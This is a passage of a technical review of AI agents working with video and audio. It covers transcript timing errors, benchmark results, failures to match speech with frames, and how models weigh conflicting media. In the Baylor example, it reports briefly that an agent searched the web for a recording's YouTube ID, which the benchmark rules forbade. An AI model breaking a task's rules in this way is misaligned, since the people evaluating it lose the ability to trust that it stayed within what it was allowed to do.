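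These checks require extra model calls, so a fair comparison has to account for the added computation. *NexSight* (2026), whose agent explores time windows and then zooms in on single frames, counts the tokens its helper model uses. *Temporal Tree of Thought* (Huang and Satoh, 2026) instead holds the number of frames constant. Its system divides a video into a tree of segments and opens only the branches that seem relevant to the question. It improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.5%, 4.6% and 4.4% on three video-understanding benchmarks, without any training.

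Google built a similar search into Gemini, announced in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026). The model chooses which parts of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or a transcript. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) lists Google's results comparing Gemini 3.7 Flash with fixed sampling at one frame per second.

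| Benchmark | Accuracy, fixed (%) | Accuracy, agentic (%) | Tokens per query, fixed | Tokens per query, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80,900 | 33,600 |
| LVBench | 85.1 | 88.6 | 300,300 | 36,000 |
| 1H-VideoQA | 87.5 | 88.5 | 397,600 | 47,700 |

The savings in tokens are much larger than the gains in accuracy. Google says the cost falls by up to 66%, compared with the 88% cut in tokens. PPC Land suggests that the search produces more reasoning, which Google bills at the higher rate for output. Google ran these tests itself, and they don't measure whether the model gives the right time for an event. They are also much easier than VideoZeroBench, where the same model answered only a quarter of the questions correctly.

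The search can also slightly delay the start of an answer on short clips. For clips under five minutes, Google recommends fixed sampling when speed matters or the task needs precision across the entire clip. The courier's video probably belongs in that group. Fixed sampling at one frame per second would have captured a 3-second throw in at least three frames.

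## Transcripts and sampled frames compared with direct video and audio input

Video frames have no sound, no matter how many an agent samples. To follow the argument over the tip in the courier's video, the agent would also have needed a transcript or a model that accepts audio.

Two studies from mid-2026 appear to disagree about whether agents do better with transcripts and sampled frames or with direct input. In one, direct access to images, sound and video tripled the number of tasks an agent completed. In the other, an agent working from transcripts and frames beat the strongest native multimodal model on a test of research questions.

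### What conversion keeps and loses

The most common conversion is automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text. The table lists what an agent typically gets from ASR and other conversions.

| Conversion | Keeps | Usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transcript | Words | Times, speakers, tone, overlapping speech, other sounds |
| Transcript with times and speaker labels | Words, approximate times, turns | Tone, much overlapping speech, other sounds |
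| Still frames | Objects, postures, text on screen | Sound, motion, anything between frames |
| Text recognition on frames | Words on screen | Pictures, colours, gestures |
| Loudness or pitch curve | When a sound occurs and how loud or high it is | What the sound is |

A transcript of "Fine, do it your way" reads the same whether the speaker is agreeing or furious. If two people talk at once, a speech recogniser will often drop some of the words or merge their sentences.

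Other tools can recover some of what a transcript leaves out. RUC-NLPIR prepared the recordings for OmniGAIA with a pipeline that ran speech recognition with timestamps, then speaker diarisation (working out who speaks when), a sound-event detector, and a step that tagged the setting, such as a street or a stadium. An agent can run the same tools, but it has to decide to run each one. If the transcript leaves out a doorbell that rings in the recording, the agent has no particular reason to check for one.

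Conversion also has advantages. An agent can search an hour of transcript instantly, and a program can measure the frequency of a hum more precisely than a model can estimate it from the audio.

### How a transcript gets its times

A transcript is much more useful if every word has a time, because the agent can then go straight to the right part of the video. The recogniser may supply the times, or a separate program called a forced aligner can work them out from the recording and the finished transcript. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, describes the main methods:

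- A hidden Markov model divides the recording into steps of 10 milliseconds (ms) and uses a pronunciation dictionary to assign each step to a speech sound. A word starts where its first sound starts. The Montreal Forced Aligner works this way.
- Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels each step with a character or a blank. The aligner takes a word's start and end from its first and last characters.
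- In models such as OpenAI's Whisper, the software checks which part of the audio the model gave most weight to as it wrote each word.
- Some newer models predict the times directly, as part of their output.

CTC has a built-in timing problem. Its training rewards the right characters in the right order, wherever they fall within the word, so the model learns to mark each character for one or two steps and label everything else blank. Zolkepli measured this on 11,025 words with hand-marked boundaries. Typically, two-thirds of the steps inside a word were blank, the first character came 33 ms after the word began, and the last ended 26 ms before the word did.

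These errors can add false pauses to a transcript. Zolkepli found gaps of at least 0.1 seconds at about half of all word boundaries in Malaysian speech collections aligned with one popular CTC tool. A separate speech detector detected speech at the midpoint of 85% to 92% of these gaps. An agent that used such a transcript to cut the silences out of an interview would cut into words.

Whisper also places words about 150 ms too early, according to *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open models and nine commercial services on recordings with hand-marked word boundaries. The error is nearly the same at both ends of a word, so word lengths look right and checking durations won't reveal it. Seven of eight commercial recognisers marked the starts of words late, three of them by more than 50 ms.

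Earlier tests could easily miss errors of this size because they typically counted a word's time as correct within a tolerance of 200 ms or more, as Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) note in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*. Yeh and colleagues also found that only some of Whisper's attention heads, the components that weigh different parts of the audio, track word positions accurately. Using only those heads gives better times without retraining.

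A speech recogniser can transcribe words accurately but still misjudge when they were spoken. On clean read speech, the open model Parakeet misrecognised only 2.4% of the words, but its word boundaries were off by 79 ms on average. Google's Chirp 2 misrecognised more words, 4.2%, but its boundaries were off by only 33 ms. Some systems also report times only in steps of 80 ms, which limits their precision. Half of all times fall within 20 ms of a step, so even a system that always chose the nearest step would place about half of all boundaries to within 20 ms.

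The usual remedy is to pass the recognised words to a separate aligner. When Chu and colleagues combined the transcript from Qwen3-ASR with times from the Montreal Forced Aligner, the average error fell to about 22 ms, which is roughly as good as human work. In a study Zolkepli cites, four transcribers' placements of the same word boundaries differed by 26 ms on average. Zolkepli's own aligner, a version of Whisper trained on human-placed boundaries, has an average error of 11.6 ms on read speech and 16.0 ms on real telephone calls.

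A timing error of 150 ms, or four or five frames of ordinary video, doesn't matter much for many agent tasks, because the slide on screen rarely changes that fast. It does matter for subtitles, for cutting between words, and for any task where the agent must state exactly when something happened. The file format can add to the error. Zolkepli found that converting telephone-quality audio to MP3 delayed it by 138 ms, so times taken from an archived call may not match the original recording.

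### The same model with and without sound and video

*MMTB* (MultiMedia-TerminalBench; Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what native access to audio and video adds. In its 105 tasks, an agent works with audio and video files through a command line. Most come from paid jobs on freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. The agent might repair subtitles, pick the best take of an actor's line, or list who agreed to do what in a meeting. A program scores the finished file, and each run stops after ten minutes.

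Heo and colleagues gave every version of the agent the same model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and command line, and changed only which types of file the model could open directly. Every version could still transcribe speech, extract frames, run text recognition and write its own analysis programs.

| What the model could open directly | Tasks completed (%) | Average time (seconds) | Average cost per task ($) |
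|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.4 | 538 | 0.77 |
| Text, images | 10.5 | 544 | 2.06 |
| Text, audio | 25.7 | 493 | 1.99 |
| Text, video | 28.6 | 417 | 1.12 |
| Text, audio, video | 27.6 | 419 | 1.03 |
| Text, images, audio | 33.3 | 460 | 1.74 |
| Text, images, video | 33.3 | 434 | 1.28 |
| Text, images, audio, video | 37.1 | 442 | 1.23 |

The agent completed 13 tasks with text only, 11 with text and images, and 39 with text, images, audio and video. Each version ran once, so the difference between 13 and 11 is probably chance, but the rise to 39 is far too large to be chance.

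The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because that agent's harness also helped it by hiding the audio or video tool when the folder had no files for that tool to open. With all the tools always visible, as in the other rows, the agent completed 32.4%, slightly less than with images plus only one of audio or video. So the large gain comes from adding sound or video, and having separate tools for both adds little, perhaps because Gemini normally receives a video's soundtrack along with its pictures.

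Hiding unneeded tools helped because the agent tended to check its evidence twice. In some runs it watched a video, then extracted the sound and listened to that too. In two of these runs, it ran out of time before writing the required file. In another, it corrected some subtitles using timing estimated from a transcript and left them all 0.7 seconds off.

The benefit of native access varied by type of task. On 23 tasks about meetings, compliance and business documents, the share completed rose from 13.0% with text only to 56.5% with full access. On 23 tasks about acting, music and language coaching, it rose from 8.7% to only 26.1%. When asked to choose a musical take, the text-only agent read the brief and guessed a file name, the agent that could open images plotted the pitch of each take, and the agents with audio listened to the takes. Access to audio didn't make the model a reliable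 judge of music, though. Even with full access, it completed only two of the 11 tasks that require an understanding of music.

MMTB may overstate the gap for ordinary work. Heo and colleagues screened out tasks that baseline agents found easy, which probably removed some tasks that an agent could have done with just a transcript and a few frames.

### What conversion costs

The text-only agent was the cheapest per attempt, but it failed so often that each completed task cost about $6.24, compared with $3.31 for the fully equipped agent.

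Heo and colleagues also compared costs on tasks that both the fully equipped agent and a less equipped one completed, where the less equipped agent had to convert files it couldn't open. Conversion cost 1.6 to 7.7 times as much on average, depending on what the agent lacked, and 42 times as much in the worst case. Each average covers only four to 14 tasks, so a few extreme runs may dominate it. The averages also exclude runs in which conversion failed or took too long.

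The extra cost came from agents repeatedly trying to get the same evidence. They sampled frames, transcribed segments, installed analysis software, and then went back to refine their time estimates.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, shows that converting audio and video well can still beat direct input on some tasks. Running GPT-5.2, which couldn't open audio or video, it completed 17 tasks, including six that the fully equipped Gemini agent did not. The Gemini agent completed the other 11 and 28 more, for a total of 39. Neither agent completed another 60.

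Codex's six included removing a constant hum, repairing swapped stereo channels and turning a photographed page into text. A program can do these jobs using signal measurements or text recognition. One of Gemini's 28 was checking whether a screen reader's speech matched the item highlighted on screen. Codex tried this with a transcript and text recognition on frames, but ran out of time. The two agents differ in model and harness as well as in direct access to video and audio, so the comparison is better evidence of which jobs suit each agent than of the effect of native perception.

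The two agents also failed in different ways. In 47% of the fully equipped agent's 66 failures, it had the relevant evidence but misinterpreted or misused it. This category includes both mishearing a word and drawing the wrong conclusion from a word heard correctly, so only some of these are perception failures in this report's sense. Problems setting up and running tools accounted for another 24% of its failures. Codex had 88 failures, and in 39% of them it ran out of time while setting up or running tools.

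### Where transcripts and frames did better

In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave questions about video and audio to Codex and Claude Code, which ran models that accept only text and images. The agents extracted frames, installed speech recognisers, wrote their own programs and searched the web.

The table compares GPT-5.4 in Codex with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the audio and video directly. "Highest" and "high" are levels of reasoning effort, and the researchers removed image access only at "high". SocialOmni tests social perception and recognising people, and LVOmniBench tests understanding of long videos with sound. The figures for these two cover the first 100 questions at each level tested.

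| Test | GPT-5.4, highest | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, high, no image access | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGAIA | 75.0 | 61.4 | 64.4 | 66.1 |
| SocialOmni, level 1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| LVOmniBench | 57.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| VideoZeroBench | 27.6 | 27.2 | 19.0 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4 beat Gemini by almost nine points on OmniGAIA but trailed it by 15 on SocialOmni and 12 on LVOmniBench. On OmniGAIA, GPT-5.4 scored 55.0% at the lowest effort setting and overtook Gemini only at the highest.

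In the column without image access, GPT-5.4 did about as well on OmniGAIA and SocialOmni as it did with images, but it lost 17 points on LVOmniBench. The agent could still run text recognition and download other models, so it still had some indirect access to the images, but OmniGAIA evidently doesn't require the main model to look at them itself.

A transcript was enough for one OmniGAIA question because the agent needed only a name from the audio. The question includes a photograph of a campus tour sign and an audio guide to a sports facility in Texas, and asks for the distance between the two places. The agent recognised Baylor University from the sign. Its first speech recogniser returned nothing intelligible, so it searched the web for the recording's YouTube ID, which the rules did not allow. It then installed Whisper, whose transcript named Cheer Athletics in Plano. The agent looked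 up both locations and correctly calculated the distance as 169 kilometres.

Chen and colleagues found that their agents also used far fewer tokens than the native models, which seems to contradict the high cost of conversion on MMTB. The length of the recordings probably explains much of the difference. Gemini usually uses about 300 tokens per second of video with sound. The median MMTB task has only 80 seconds of recordings, so watching them in full takes about 24,000 tokens. A 30-minute video takes over half a million, so an agent that finds the answer in a transcript saves many tokens.

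### What went wrong on OmniGAIA

Chen and colleagues sorted their agents' failures into six types:

- Audio perception: the agent mishears words or attributes them to the wrong speaker.
- Video perception: it samples blank or irrelevant frames, misreads text on screen or gets events in the wrong order.
- Insufficient exploration: it answers from clues in the question, or stops looking too soon.
- Knowledge retrieval: it perceives the media correctly but connects them with the wrong outside fact.
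- Reasoning and calculation: it has the right evidence but uses a wrong formula or drops a condition.
- Tools and environment: it chooses the right tool, but missing software, permissions or resource limits get in the way.

Knowledge retrieval was the most common type of failure for three of the four agents, making up 43% of failures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40% for Kimi K2.5 and 35% for MiniMax M2.7. Another 28% of MiniMax's failures were video perception errors. GPT-5.4 at its lowest effort had more evenly spread failures, with 27% from retrieval, 21% from tools and 20% from insufficient exploration. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and it agreed with people on the main cause in 84% of a human-labelled sample.

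In a typical retrieval error, the agent had to watch a video of a surfing town in British Columbia and say how far boats there must stay from killer whales. It correctly identified the town as Tofino, then found a special 400-metre rule for part of the coast and gave that as its answer without checking whether the rule covered Tofino. The right answer was 200 metres.

Better instructions prevented many such errors. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 "skills", which are written guides on matters such as when to search and what to verify before answering. Another agent wrote the best guides after studying logs of earlier runs, and they raised the OmniGAIA score at high effort from 61.4% to 76.7%. Guides that the agent revised itself, using only feedback on which of its answers were right, raised it to 73.0%. Since a guide can't improve how well a model perceives images or sound, much of the original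 shortfall must have come from how the agent worked. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because a guide can be fitted too closely to one benchmark.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. To build OmniGAIA, RUC-NLPIR had one model describe the recordings in words and a text model write questions from those descriptions. The pipeline then extended the questions with facts from the web. Human reviewers checked each question against the original media, but details that are lost when a recording is described in words were unlikely to get into the questions. MMTB's tasks often depend on such details, like the moment a sound starts or the way an actor says a line.

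Heo and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its access to the media, so their result is better evidence of what native perception contributes. Chen and colleagues instead compared two different models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so GPT-5.4 may have won on OmniGAIA because it was better at research, even though it can't take audio input.

RUC-NLPIR's own experiment supports this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.7% on OmniGAIA when it received all the media directly. When it received none and had to ask a second copy of itself about the media, it scored 46.4% and made more than twice as many tool calls. When only the sound went through a tool, it scored 50.0%. Native perception therefore gives the same model a small advantage, even on the test where the coding agents did so well. The advantage is much smaller than on MMTB, partly because a copy of Gemini that can listen and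 answer questions is far better at turning media into text than an ordinary speech recogniser.

MMTB's ten-minute limit also puts agents that have to convert media at a disadvantage. The text-only agent used almost nine of the ten minutes on average. In the Baylor example, the agent began installing Whisper at step 11 and didn't have a usable transcript until step 33, so a strict time limit might have ended the run before the agent had the name. Heo and colleagues didn't test longer limits. They expect more time could fix some of the tool failures, but not the cases where the conversion had already lost the evidence.

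### Later results

Coding agents no longer lead on OmniGAIA in more recent results. *Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a new score of 79.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, above both the 66.1% that Chen and colleagues report for the same model and GPT-5.4's 75.0%. The 13-point difference between Gemini's two scores suggests that the prompt, the tools or the grading matter more than the original gap between the coding agents and Gemini. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer native model, has also scored higher than GPT-5.4.

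Ma and colleagues' system scored 81.4%, only seven more correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, at less than half the cost per question. It combines the two approaches: GPT-5.2 plans the work from text alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro processes video and audio on request. The system keeps a list of open questions, confirmed findings and conflicts between sources. Without that list, the same two models scored 60.3%. In a harness that gave them tools but no structure for organising the results, they scored 5.6%.

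Because planning and perception are separate, Ma and colleagues could replace one model at a time:

| Planning | Perception | OmniGAIA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 63.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7 |

On this benchmark, planning limits performance more than perception does. A weak planner with excellent perception got almost nothing right, while a strong planner with a small perception model answered nearly two-thirds of the questions. But weaker perception lowered the score by about 16 points or more, and in the full system, perception and web retrieval together caused about three-quarters of the 67 remaining failures.

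Jobs that require producing a media file are still hard for agents that rely on conversion. Chen and colleagues built TerminalBench-O, a set of 50 such jobs. In one, the agent must cut a highlight clip of a single player from a 90-minute football broadcast, given the player's shirt number. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24% of the jobs at best. More reasoning effort made no difference, although it had added 20 points for GPT-5.4 on OmniGAIA. GPT-5.5's average score was 0.71 out of 1, so many failed jobs were probably close to complete. Chen and colleagues didn't test any agent with native video and sound on these jobs, so it is unknown how many failures direct access would have prevented.

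## Matching evidence across speech, images, video and documents

An agent that can hear a recording and see its frames still has to work out which words belong with which picture. This is cross-modal alignment, and it can involve three kinds of match:

- Same time: a spoken phrase and a video frame come from the same moment.
- Same thing: two sources refer to the same person, product, place or document.
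- Same claim: two sources make a statement about the same fact, and the agent has to establish whether they agree.

To match evidence by time, an agent must put all timestamps on the same timeline. If it cuts a clip starting at second 20 of a video, a phrase five seconds into the clip occurs at second 25 of the original. If a separate microphone started recording 12 seconds before the camera, the agent must subtract 12 seconds from every audio timestamp to find the matching frame. If the agent skips these conversions, it will open a frame from the wrong moment, and no tool will report an error.

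To match things across two sources, the agent needs a feature that appears in both, such as a name, a serial number or an unusual shape. To compare claims, it usually also has to match the things and times they refer to. A speaker who says sales rose by 8% contradicts a chart that shows 5% only if both refer to the same company and period.

An agent can read every source correctly and still pair them wrongly, for instance if it loses track of the order of a set of images. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-VL wrote a report from three images about Japan: a population table, a plot of unemployment, and a plot of assets and output. Its headings named all three subjects but attached each one to the wrong image. There are six ways to match three headings to three images and 120 ways to match five to five, and only one is right in each case.

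### The delivery-work video

In one failed TOBench run, the agent had to match what a video showed with what was being said at the time. A content creator supplies a video that gives three reasons not to work as an UberEats courier. The creator asks for an Instagram caption in a Word document and for the frame that shows a screenshot of their working hours, which appears while they discuss the first reason.

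The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, transcribed the speech and exported 42 frames, one per second. The printed part of the log shows it opening the frames at seconds 5, 18 and 40. It then saved the frame at second 40 as the working-hours screenshot. According to Pi3AI, the correct screenshot appears near the beginning of the video, and the saved frame shows an unrelated outdoor scene.

Pi3AI blames the model for failing to map the speech onto the video's timeline, but the speech tool may have made this harder. It returned the transcript in a field named "srt_text". SRT is a subtitle format in which every line has a start and end time, but the transcript in the log has no times. The tool probably dropped them, since its output in another printed run has none either, though Pi3AI may have removed them when it shortened the log for printing.

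Even without timestamps, the order of the words was enough to rule out second 40. The speaker introduces the topic in 18 words, spends 50 words on the first reason, and then moves on to tips. At three words per second, the first reason would run from about second 6 to second 23. The frame at second 40 is the second to last, and by then the speaker has almost certainly moved on to the third reason.

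The tool probably lost the exact times, but the transcript preserved the order, which the model ignored. Bad timing can't fully explain the mistake, because the model opened the frame at second 40 before saving it, and an outdoor scene is easy to tell apart from a screen of working hours.

A transcript with timestamps would have narrowed the search. If it had placed the first reason between seconds 6 and 23, and the words "60 hours a week" at second 11, the agent would have had 18 frames to check instead of 42 and could have started with those around second 11. It would still have needed to look a few seconds to either side, since a video editor may show a screenshot slightly before or after the speaker mentions it. Speech recognisers often misplace words by a fraction of a second, but that hardly matters when the frames are a second apart.

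The agent could probably also have estimated the times itself. TOBench includes tools for cutting audio, so the agent could have split the recording into ten-second pieces and transcribed each one.

### The notebook tutorial

In another TOBench run, a software instructor supplies a 46-second video about reading an Excel table with pandas, a Python library for working with data. The instructor wants a written tutorial with two parts, "Data Preparation" and "Code Example", and a supporting video frame for each part. Pi3AI does not name the model this agent uses.

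The agent handled one conflict between its sources well. The transcript describes a CSV file (a plain-text table), not an Excel file. The agent noticed this, checked the video and wrote the tutorial about CSV files. It also worked out that "Pandas.Read under Score CSV" in the transcript meant the command `pandas.read_csv`, which was visible on screen.

It was less careful with the pictures. It exported a frame every five seconds and opened four of the ten frames. After viewing the first two, it listed the files in the folder as "data.csv" and "Untitled.ipynb". After the next two, it listed the same files as "animals.csv" and "Jupyter Notebook.ipynb". It also first said the frame at 10 seconds showed code, and later that it showed the folder. It never mentioned either contradiction.

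The tutorial probably uses "animals.csv", because the agent read that name again in two later frames. The earlier names are very common defaults, so the model may have filled them in without reading them. Comparing the two readings would have shown that at least one was wrong.

For the tutorial, the agent exported new frames from seconds 2 and 22, opened them and judged them suitable. Pi3AI reports that the frames were wrong because the agent failed to align the transcript with the video. It doesn't say which frames would have been right, so it is unclear how far off the agent was. The agent chose each frame by what it appeared to show, without linking it to the sentence it was supposed to illustrate. Here too, the transcript had no timestamps to make this easy.

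### What a user means by "this one"

People often refer to things without naming them, especially when they expect the listener to see what they see. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu et al., 2026) tests whether agents can match such references to the right database entry. The benchmark has 1,590 tasks based on 68 first-person videos, each 10 to 30 seconds long, from shops, kitchens, restaurants, warehouses and homes.

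Users in these tasks refer to things by position ("the bottle on the left"), by action ("the one I just picked up") or by order, such as the second item they pointed to. In one task, a user has $10 and wants two bottles of the drink in their left hand, or one if two cost too much. The agent has to find the drink in the video, identify it, look up its price and put the right number in the cart. It passes only if it makes all the necessary tool calls and leaves the database in the correct state.

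Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of eight models, passed 34.95% of the tasks, averaged over three ways of interacting with a simulated user. The best open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, passed 19.14%. Liu and colleagues found that most failures came from misunderstanding the video or the user's references to it, or from faulty logic.

The models averaged 22.86% on household tasks but only 9.05% on restaurant tasks. Household objects are usually easy to tell apart, whereas menus are dense and many dishes look alike. Restaurant tasks also involve more conditions, such as allergens and nutrition, so harder matching probably explains only part of the gap.

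A conversation can help an agent recover from a bad match. Five of the eight models did better in conversation than when they received the whole task at once and had to finish it alone. Qwen3.6-Plus had a pass rate of 24.84% in conversation and 8.30% alone. One reason is that the simulated user objects to obvious mistakes, such as offering a bitter wine after a request for a sweet one. The user also presents the task one step at a time, which reduces the need for planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, did better alone, with a pass rate of 41.60% compared with 36.21% in conversation.

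### Matching across images

*AgentVista* includes tasks that require matching things across several pictures. In one, the agent must match a style of flooring, check that it has the right room, look up the product and calculate the cost. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, solving 27.3% of the benchmark's 209 tasks.

Of the 14 models, 13 scored higher on tasks with several images than on tasks with one. Gemini 3 Pro solved 36.84% of the tasks with several images and 23.68% of those with one. This suggests that matching across images is not the main obstacle, since that would make tasks with several images harder. The two groups contain different tasks, so the extra images may not have caused the higher scores. But *AgentVista* offers a plausible reason why they would help. Another view often reveals a detail that the first one hides, and this can outweigh the difficulty of matching the two.

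### From a video clue to a web page

An agent that searches the web has to match what it saw with pages that may never mention the picture or video. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present VideoDR in *Watching, Reasoning and Searching*, a set of 500 questions that require both a video and the web. They discarded any question that a person could answer from only one of the two. In one example, the agent has to recognise a museum from a video, find which of its recommended exhibits is nearest the entrance, and give that exhibit's catalogue number.

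Each model ran in two set-ups. In one, the model wrote down the clues from the video and then searched using only those notes. In the other, it received the video and searched without writing notes first, but could not watch the video again.

| Model | Accuracy with written clues (%) | Accuracy with direct video (%) | Tokens with written clues | Tokens with direct video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.8 | 53.6 | 80,000 | 199,000 |
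| GPT-5.4 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 109,000 | 102,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35.0 | 34.6 | 168,000 | 301,000 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.6 | 33.6 | 60,000 | 77,000 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.8 | 21.8 | 57,000 | 96,000 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 16.0 | 15.4 | 61,000 | 65,000 |

The two strongest models beat the human average of 40.2% in both set-ups. Liu and colleagues argue that written clues help a model remember what it is looking for during a long search. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because on the 217 hardest questions, direct video lowered the scores of four of the six models by at most five questions each. For most of the models, the practical difference is in token use. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about two and a half times as many tokens with direct video and scored 1.8 points higher.

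Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed to find an answer. Of its 232 wrong answers with direct video, 95 were numerical errors, 86 were categorical errors, and only four were "not found". Liu and colleagues link the categorical errors to mistakes in the first viewing. A model that misidentifies the museum can search competently and still return a real catalogue number from the wrong collection. Neither set-up lets the model rewatch the video during the search to correct the mistake.

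### From a picture to a cited report

MMDeepResearch-Bench tests longer work. In each of its 140 tasks, a system receives a question with one or more images, such as screenshots, charts or tables, and must write a research report with citations. Of 28 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 50.59 out of 100.

One part of the score measures whether the report uses the supplied images correctly. A judge model compares the report with a written description of each image and fails it for serious mistakes, such as a wrong identity. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, at 52.45%.

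Huang and colleagues sorted the failed reports of two pairs of systems by type of mistake. In the first pair, Qwen3-VL-235B, which can see images, made more errors in reading details such as small digits, dates and table cells than the text-only Qwen3-235B. The text-only model received the names of the image files but not the images, so it had no digits to misread and failed in other ways. Qwen3-VL-235B also passed the image check far more often, on 43.57% of reports compared with 17.14%. The result shows that misreading details remains a problem once a model can see images, not that removing the images would help.

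The other pair compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini Deep Research, an agent that uses the same model for longer searches. The agent's citations supported more of its claims, but its failed reports contained more cases of mistaken identity, including evidence tied to the wrong person or thing. A citation can fully support a sentence about a company even if the logo in the user's picture belongs to a different company. Longer searches may also turn up more similar names that the agent could confuse. Huang and colleagues examined only the finished reports, so they can't tell whether these mistakes began with the image, the search or the writing.

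Both findings need some caution because each rests on a single pair of systems. The judge is also inconsistent on this check. When it scored the same Gemini 3.1 Pro reports repeatedly, two verdicts on a report agreed only 73.3% of the time on average.

### When the sources conflict

Sources may contradict each other even when an agent has matched them correctly. A product's label may conflict with the catalogue, or a speaker may misquote the slide. Ideally, the agent would look for more evidence or tell the user about the conflict. In experiments that force models to choose, they tend to favour one medium over another.

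Research on models that take text and images has mostly found that they favour text. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Deng and colleagues as evidence that such models let text override what a picture shows. Its own experiment on ten newer models that also take sound produced a different result.

Yan and colleagues built 1,000 examples in which a sentence, a picture and a sound each had a different subject, such as an animal, a vehicle and a musical instrument. Ten models had to choose which subject each example was mainly about. Eight chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text in 52%. When only two media were present, all ten preferred pictures to text or sound, and text to sound.

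None of the three options was correct, so these results measure preferences rather than mistakes. Asking what an example is "mainly about" may also encourage a model to describe the picture.

*Tri-PvP* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a model senses directly, such as a dog's bark, from evidence stated in words, such as a voice saying "there is a dog". Across 8,000 conflicts, most models leaned more towards direct evidence in images but towards statements in audio. Yan and colleagues mostly used sounds such as birdsong or machinery, so their models might have given more weight to speech. If so, an agent is more likely to act on a narrator's words than on a doorbell in the background.

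When speech and written text conflict, models still tend to follow the text. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) gave audio models spoken and written facts that contradicted each other, and the models strongly favoured the written ones. The experiment tested both input orders to make sure that order didn't explain the result.

A model might also favour the text because it is bad at following instructions about which source to trust. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) controls for this by repeating the test with two conflicting texts and the same hints about their reliability. If a model follows the hints with two texts but not when one source is audio, its problem is specific to audio.

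*C³PO* (2026), which combines video, audio, images and text, reports that models often rely too much on text or sound and underuse visual evidence. This is almost the reverse of what Yan and colleagues found. The tasks differ, and *C³PO* used Gemini to generate its examples and another model to grade the answers, so neither result is conclusive. The safest conclusion is that models strongly favor some types of evidence over others, but which type they favor depends on the model, the question and the form of the evidence. A developer who expects a certain kind of conflict, such as invoices that disagree with phone calls, would have to test that combination.

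### Repairs

Training can reduce a model's preference for the wrong medium. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested this on 510 cases where an image and a sound conflicted and the sound gave the correct answer. The most successful training used all four combinations in a two-by-two grid of image and sound evidence. The table shows how the model's answers changed, in percent.

| Extra training | Followed the sound | Followed the image | No usable answer |
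|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 |
| Complete grid | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 |
| One direction of the grid only | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 |
| One medium sometimes left out | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 |

All three kinds of training made the model follow the image less often, but only training on the complete grid made it follow the sound much more often. With the other two, a rise in unusable answers accounted for most of the drop. A model trained on conflicts in only one direction may learn a simple rule, such as always answering no, instead of learning to use the sound. Even after the best training, the model gave the wrong answer or no answer in almost four cases out of ten.

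Some repairs work without retraining the whole model. *Tri-PvP* used contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's predictions by comparing them with its predictions for an altered input. This partly reduced the preference for images without harming the model's general abilities. Yan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the model's internal states to detect which medium the model was about to rely on. On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in a picture, the classifiers scored a hallucinated answer higher than a sound one about 94% of the time. A harness could make the agent look again when the score is high, but only if the developer can access the model's internal states.

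For an agent that uses a closed model, it is more practical to change how the agent records evidence. One option is a shared timeline, a list that places each sentence, frame and sound at its time in the original recording. In the delivery-work task, the list would have put the words "60 hours a week" next to the frames from the same seconds. The experimental support is indirect. In the TimeLens experiments, writing the time before each frame helped a model locate events, but they didn't test whether it also helps a model match events with speech.

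Agents could also link every claim to its evidence. Huang and colleagues instruct all their systems to put a citation next to each factual claim and to show the image behind any claim that depends on one. Because every system gets the same instruction, their results can't show how much the links help. Gemini Deep Research's errors suggest that a web address alone isn't enough. The link should also record why the agent believes the page and the picture are about the same thing, such as a matching model number.

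The best evidence for this kind of record comes from Omni-Decision. It scored about 21 points higher on OmniGAIA when it kept a running list of findings and conflicts. The list also guides planning, so better matching may account for only part of that gain.

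## How a misreading spreads and escapes checking

A running list of findings helps an agent only if the findings are right. Once the agent writes down a misreading, later steps usually work from the note instead of the picture.

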